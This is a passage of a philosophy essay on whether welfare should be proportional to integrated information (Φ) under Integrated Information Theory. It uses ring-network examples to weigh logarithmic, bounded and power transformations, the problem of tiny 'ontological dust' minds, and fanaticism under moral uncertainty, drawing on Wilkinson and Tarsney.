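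With numbers this large, the strength and duration of pleasure hardly matter. One second of pleasure in the large ring, at a thousandth of the small rings' valence, would outweigh 80 years of pleasure in 10^26 small rings. The large ring would be an extreme super-beneficiary, even though it consists of 40 gates that never change state.

### Losing one unit

The proved lower bound for a 41-unit ring is about 500 times the bound for a 40-unit ring. If the bounds were the true values, the 40-unit ring would have 0.2% of the welfare of the 41-unit ring.

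Doubly exponential growth makes the difference far larger. If Φ is about 2^(2^N), then with one unit fewer it is:

2^(2^(N − 1)) = √(2^(2^N))

Removing one unit therefore reduces Φ to about its square root. For example, if one unit gets stuck at OFF in the 20-unit network where a unit stays OFF only if every unit is OFF, the other 19 form the same kind of network. By the same hand arithmetic as before, Φ falls from about 10^315,647 to about 10^157,821. If welfare is proportional to Φ, it would fall to one part in 10^157,826 of its former value.

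The other functions give very different answers. The double logarithm of Φ falls by 5%, and the bounded function hardly changes. The logarithm of Φ falls by half, and halves again with each further unit lost, so a complex of a thousand units that lost ten would keep less than a thousandth of its welfare. Taking the logarithm therefore isn't enough to avoid the problem for networks whose Φ grows this fast.

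If human complexes grew this way, ordinary differences between people would make enormous differences to their welfare. Someone whose complex had one unit more than anyone else's would have about the square of the next person's welfare, more than everyone else's combined. Who this person is might also keep changing. Barrett and colleagues note that, according to IIT, the borders of conscious systems shift as matter moves and interacts. A person's N could therefore rise and fall during a single headache, and nearly all of its badness would occur when N was highest.

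### Which assumption to give up

The lost-unit result holds only if Φ is the quantity of consciousness, welfare is proportional to that quantity, and Φ grows doubly exponentially in the relevant complexes. The last assumption is only a conjecture for brains. But dropping it changes the result little, because even the ring's slower growth implies that a single unit can account for more than 99% of the welfare at stake.

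IIT doesn't include the claim that welfare is proportional to Φ, so one can reject that claim and keep the whole theory. The Global Priorities Institute treats as an open question whether two equally intense pains could differ in their degree of consciousness in a way that affects how bad they are. The lost-unit case is a reason to think that any such effect is much smaller than proportionality would imply.

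The collapse of Φ when a complex loses one unit is also a reason to doubt that Φ measures how much someone feels. Suppose a woman loses one unit of her complex overnight and has the same toothache as yesterday. She remembers yesterday's pain and says that today's is about as bad. Φ has collapsed without her noticing, as in the split-brain case. Here it is harder to blame a faulty comparison, because everything she uses to remember, compare and speak could be intact except for one unit. Barrett and colleagues also question the link, saying it is "not well-defined" which aspect of experience Φ captures.

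A defender of proportional value could answer that Φ measures how much an experience exists, whether or not its subject can tell. But they would then need a separate argument that existing more makes a pain worse.

Accepting this result would mean giving a dentist's last dose of anaesthetic to a patient with a mild ache and an intact complex instead of a patient in agony whose complex lost a unit last week. Intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, and a true theory may have shocking consequences. But justifying this choice would take very strong independent evidence that value is proportional to Φ, and there is none.

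### Which transformations keep the meaning of Φ

Taking a logarithm does more than change the unit, because it alters the ratios between values. In measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, a quantity with a true zero and an arbitrary unit keeps its ratios when the unit changes. A 10-kilogram stone is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram stone whether we measure in kilograms or pounds.

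Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, say that IIT implies Φ is a fundamental physical quantity, analogous to mass, charge or energy. If so, we can measure Φ in any unit. The proportional ratio stays at 6.8 × 10^38 whatever the unit, but the logarithmic ratio changes. If Φ is measured in millions of ibits, the logarithms for the two rings are 1.4 and 40.3, and their ratio rises from 6.2 to 28. In billions of ibits, the small ring's logarithm is negative, so a pleasant experience would count as a harm. The ratio of double logarithms also depends on the base, and is 1.6 in base 2 but 1.9 in base 10.

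One can repair the logarithm by adding a constant c:

welfare = log₁₀ (1 + Φ / c)

This is zero when Φ is zero and never negative. But c now determines where the curve starts to flatten. With c at 1 ibit the ratio is 6.2, and with c at 10^60 ibits it returns to 6.8 × 10^38, because both rings are then on the nearly straight part of the curve. The bounded function has the same problem, and nothing in IIT suggests a value for c.

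Only power functions of Φ, such as the square root, give welfare ratios that don't depend on the unit used to measure Φ. These ratios are still enormous unless the power is tiny. With the square root, the 40-unit ring is worth about 2.6 × 10^19 of the 20-unit rings. For it to be worth only two, the power would have to be about 0.008.

The analogy with mass also has a weak point, because we can combine objects to add their masses but know of no way to combine two experiences into one that has twice as much of anything. Two equal weights on one side of a balance match a single weight of twice the mass on the other. Two separate 20-unit rings, however, are two subjects, and a single 40-unit ring has vastly more than twice the Φ of a 20-unit ring. The addition happens in the formula for Φ, which sums the strengths of distinctions and relations.

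So perhaps only the order of Φ values corresponds to anything in experience. Albantakis and colleagues claim that IIT can determine "to what degree" a system is conscious, but in one sense a ranking would be enough for that. Φ, its logarithm and its double logarithm all rank networks in the same order. If only the order corresponds to experience, there is no answer to how many times more conscious one ring is than another, and a welfare ratio needs some other basis.

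### Psychophysics and redundant relations

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner, a founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli), proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. S. S. Stevens later argued that it grows as a power of the stimulus. For loudness the power is about 0.3, so a sound has to become about ten times as intense to seem twice as loud. If value grew as Φ raised to that power, the 40-unit ring would still be worth about 450 billion small rings.

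These laws relate a stimulus outside the mind, such as sound energy, to what a person feels. According to IIT, however, Φ is the amount of consciousness itself, not a stimulus that produces it. If the amount someone feels grew with log Φ, then log Φ would be the quantity of consciousness, and IIT would be wrong to identify that quantity with Φ.

The value of a pleasure could instead grow with the logarithm of its amount. Economists often assume that extra money matters less to the rich, since people spend their first dollars on what they need most. It is hard to see why extra amounts of the same pleasure would matter less for a similar reason.

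A better argument starts from the redundancy of relations. If k distinctions share a unit, they form about 2^k relations, and taking the logarithm roughly recovers k. Someone who thinks relations only repeat what is already in the distinctions could leave the relations out and let welfare follow the total strength of the distinctions. Using Mayeux's reported strengths, this total is 189 ibits for the 20-unit ring and 774 for the 40-unit ring, a ratio of about 4. This approach doesn't need an arbitrary constant, and its rationale doesn't depend on disliking the conclusion. But it doesn't fully solve the lost-unit problem, because a network in which every subset is a distinction loses half its distinctions each time it loses a unit.

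One argument for a cap is that a subject can tell only so many of its own states apart. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit. A fixed network of 40 on–off units has about 1.1 × 10^12 possible states, so it can't distinguish more levels of pleasure than that. A 20-unit network is limited to about a million. If each noticeable step had the same value, 10^46 ibits of Φ couldn't produce 10^46 steps of welfare. A defender of proportional value could deny that the steps are equal, but would then have to explain why a step in the large ring is worth so much more than one in the small ring.

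### Flat functions and very small minds

The flatter functions have the opposite problem. Barrett and colleagues explain that, under IIT, conscious systems fill space without gaps, and nearly all of them are minute. Tononi and his coauthors call these "ontological dust". Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect an enormous difference in Φ between the cortex and such tiny systems, but a logarithm removes most of it.

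If welfare equals log₁₀(1 + Φ), a complex with a Φ of 6 ibits, the highest that Findlay and colleagues found in their small computer, would score 0.85. Fifty-five such complexes would be enough to outweigh the 40-unit ring if they had the same valence. Small complexes could therefore outweigh everything else if there were enough of them, as the largest mind can when value is proportional to Φ.

One reply is that the dust probably has no valence, so its welfare is zero on any of these functions. Barrett and colleagues instead suggest calling the dust "proto-conscious" and reserving "conscious" for structures above some level of complexity. They note that this could ease worries about giving moral status to too many things. But they don't say where the line is, and a slight increase in complexity could take a network from counting for nothing to counting in full.

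### A credence of 10^−20

Rejecting proportional value may not be enough to escape its consequences. Suppose someone gives it a credence of only 10^−20 and is otherwise certain that welfare follows the logarithm of Φ. Suppose also that both views give the 20-unit ring a welfare of 1. The expected welfare of the 40-unit ring is then:

10^−20 × 6.8 × 10^38 + (1 − 10^−20) × 6.2 ≈ 6.8 × 10^18

In expected value, the large ring counts as much as nearly seven billion billion small rings, even though this person is almost certain that the right number is about six.

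Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any modest value and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the modest value for certain. His example compares two $2,000 donations. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria, and the other funds speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future.

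The usual examples with finite prizes involve vast numbers of lives. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^52 human lives. If value followed Φ, a ring of 40 gates with an estimated Φ of 10^256 would be a much larger prize, and an engineer could build it today.

However, the calculation for the two rings depends on which ring the two views are assumed to agree about. If the 40-unit ring has a welfare of 1 on both views, the small ring has a welfare of about 1.5 × 10^−39 on the proportional view and 0.16 on the logarithmic view. With the same credences as before, the small ring's expected welfare is then 0.16, so the large ring counts for only about six small ones and the proportional view no longer dominates the comparison.

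Neither view determines which ring to use as the common standard. As Wilkinson notes, numerical values of this kind have no fixed zero or unit. Each view lets us compare the rings with each other, but not one unit of its welfare with one unit of the other view's.

Human experience is a natural standard because people know it directly. If a human's welfare has the same value on both views, a small credence in proportional value hardly changes the expected value of welfare in minds with less Φ than ours. The proportional view can at worst reduce that value to nothing, and a tiny credence gives this possibility little weight. But the proportional view can still dominate the calculation for minds with more Φ than ours, so fanaticism would be a problem for comparisons with those minds and barely one for comparisons between people and chickens.

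### Limiting the influence of each view

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes fanaticism between moral theories as a systematic tendency to give too much weight to a theory's evaluations and too little to our credence in it. Maximising expected value across theories is fanatical in this sense. The paper finds that using a trimmed mean, which ignores the extremes, partly avoids the problem, and choosing the option with the highest median avoids it completely.

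Suppose the credences are 10^−20 for proportional value, 60% for the logarithm and the rest for the double logarithm. The median welfare of the 40-unit ring, relative to the 20-unit ring, is then 6.2. The drawback of using the median is that it would still be 6.2 if the credence in proportional value were 49%, but would jump to 6.8 × 10^38 at 51%. A mean that trims 5% from each end jumps similarly when that credence passes 5%.

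Another method rescales each view so that its scores for the available options have the same spread. If the only options are helping the 40-unit ring or helping a million 20-unit rings, the two options then differ by the same amount on each view, and the view with more than half the credence determines the choice. This removes the arbitrary common standard. But an advocate of proportional value can object that the method discards the view's claim that the choice matters enormously. Adding a third option can also change the result.

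### Capping value or ignoring small chances

Many economists, including Kenneth Arrow, hold that people should maximise the expectation of a bounded utility function. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports that Robert Aumann also argued for bounded utilities, in a debate about gambles with infinite expected value. It adds that his argument doesn't rule out infinite utilities.

Capping the value one mind can contribute is a more modest step than capping the value of the whole world. Wilkinson uses many separate lives in his example because some people might accept a limit for one individual. Such a limit would stop a 40-unit ring from outweighing everyone else, but it wouldn't prevent fanaticism about a tiny chance of creating an enormous number of minds.

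A cap on the world's total value would prevent that in simple cases, but the value of helping someone would then depend on how much value already exists. If total value levels off as it nears the cap, a kind act today adds less when people in ancient Egypt were happy than when they were miserable. Wilkinson considers this dependence on remote events one of the worst consequences of rejecting fanaticism.

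Uncertainty about the cap brings the original problem back. The forum post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that some credence in unbounded value is enough to outweigh every bounded view. That follows if one takes expected values across the views and fixes a common unit for them, steps that the median and rescaling avoid.

Bradley Monton and others would ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. A rule that ignored chances below one in a quadrillion, for example, would eliminate the credence of 10^−20, but that credence is unrealistically low. Someone who gives IIT a 1% chance of being true, and proportional value a 1% chance if it is, should give the two together a chance of one in 10,000. Few people would ignore all risks of that size, so discounting tiny probabilities probably doesn't help with Φ.

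Tarsney argues that neither bounded utility nor ignoring the most extreme outcomes avoids fanaticism in general. Most real choices slightly change a probability that was already substantial, as voting does, rather than offering a tiny chance of a huge prize and nothing otherwise. For example, if there is already a 50% chance that people will create a mind with an enormous Φ, a donation might raise that chance by 10^−20. Neither creating the mind nor failing to create it is improbable, so a rule for ignoring improbable outcomes leaves both in the calculation.

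In an earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney points out that the standard axioms of rational choice under risk don't require anyone to maximise the expected number of lives saved, even if each additional life has the same value. For the same reason, someone could accept that welfare is proportional to Φ without having to maximise expected Φ. Tarsney tries to justify following expected value in ordinary cases while distinguishing them from cases with tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

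### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. One of his arguments is that most people would trade a certain benefit for a 99% chance of one ten times as large, and it seems reasonable to make a similar trade again. After about 4,600 trades, the chance is below 10^−20 and the benefit is 10^4,600 times as large. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to refuse a trade at some point, even though it offers ten times the benefit for a slightly lower probability.

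He also warns against trusting intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

These arguments support giving weight to unlikely prizes, but they don't show that proportional value deserves the most weight. Suppose someone has a credence of 10^−30 that welfare grows with the square of Φ. If the 20-unit ring's welfare is set to 1, that view adds about 5 × 10^47 to the expected welfare of the 40-unit ring, far more than the 6.8 × 10^18 from proportional value. A credence of 10^−60 in the fourth power of Φ would add more still. Someone who accepts fanaticism therefore has to consider higher powers of Φ too, with no natural place to stop unless credences fall faster than the stakes rise.

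Tiny doubts about valence matter just as much. Suppose that, if welfare grows steeply with Φ, the large ring is slightly more likely to have negative welfare than positive. The expected value then becomes hugely negative, and the best choice is to switch the ring off.

Tarsney doesn't think rationality requires either fanaticism or its opposite. He shows that a general ban on fanatical choices conflicts with three plausible principles, which are that preferences shouldn't go in circles, that one should follow a minimal dominance rule, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But he finds that deriving even a weak form of fanaticism takes more contentious premises, including that an agent must be able to rank all options. He suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should allow incomplete preferences. Someone could then refuse to rank a 10^−20 chance of helping the 40-unit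 ring against certain help for a million small rings.
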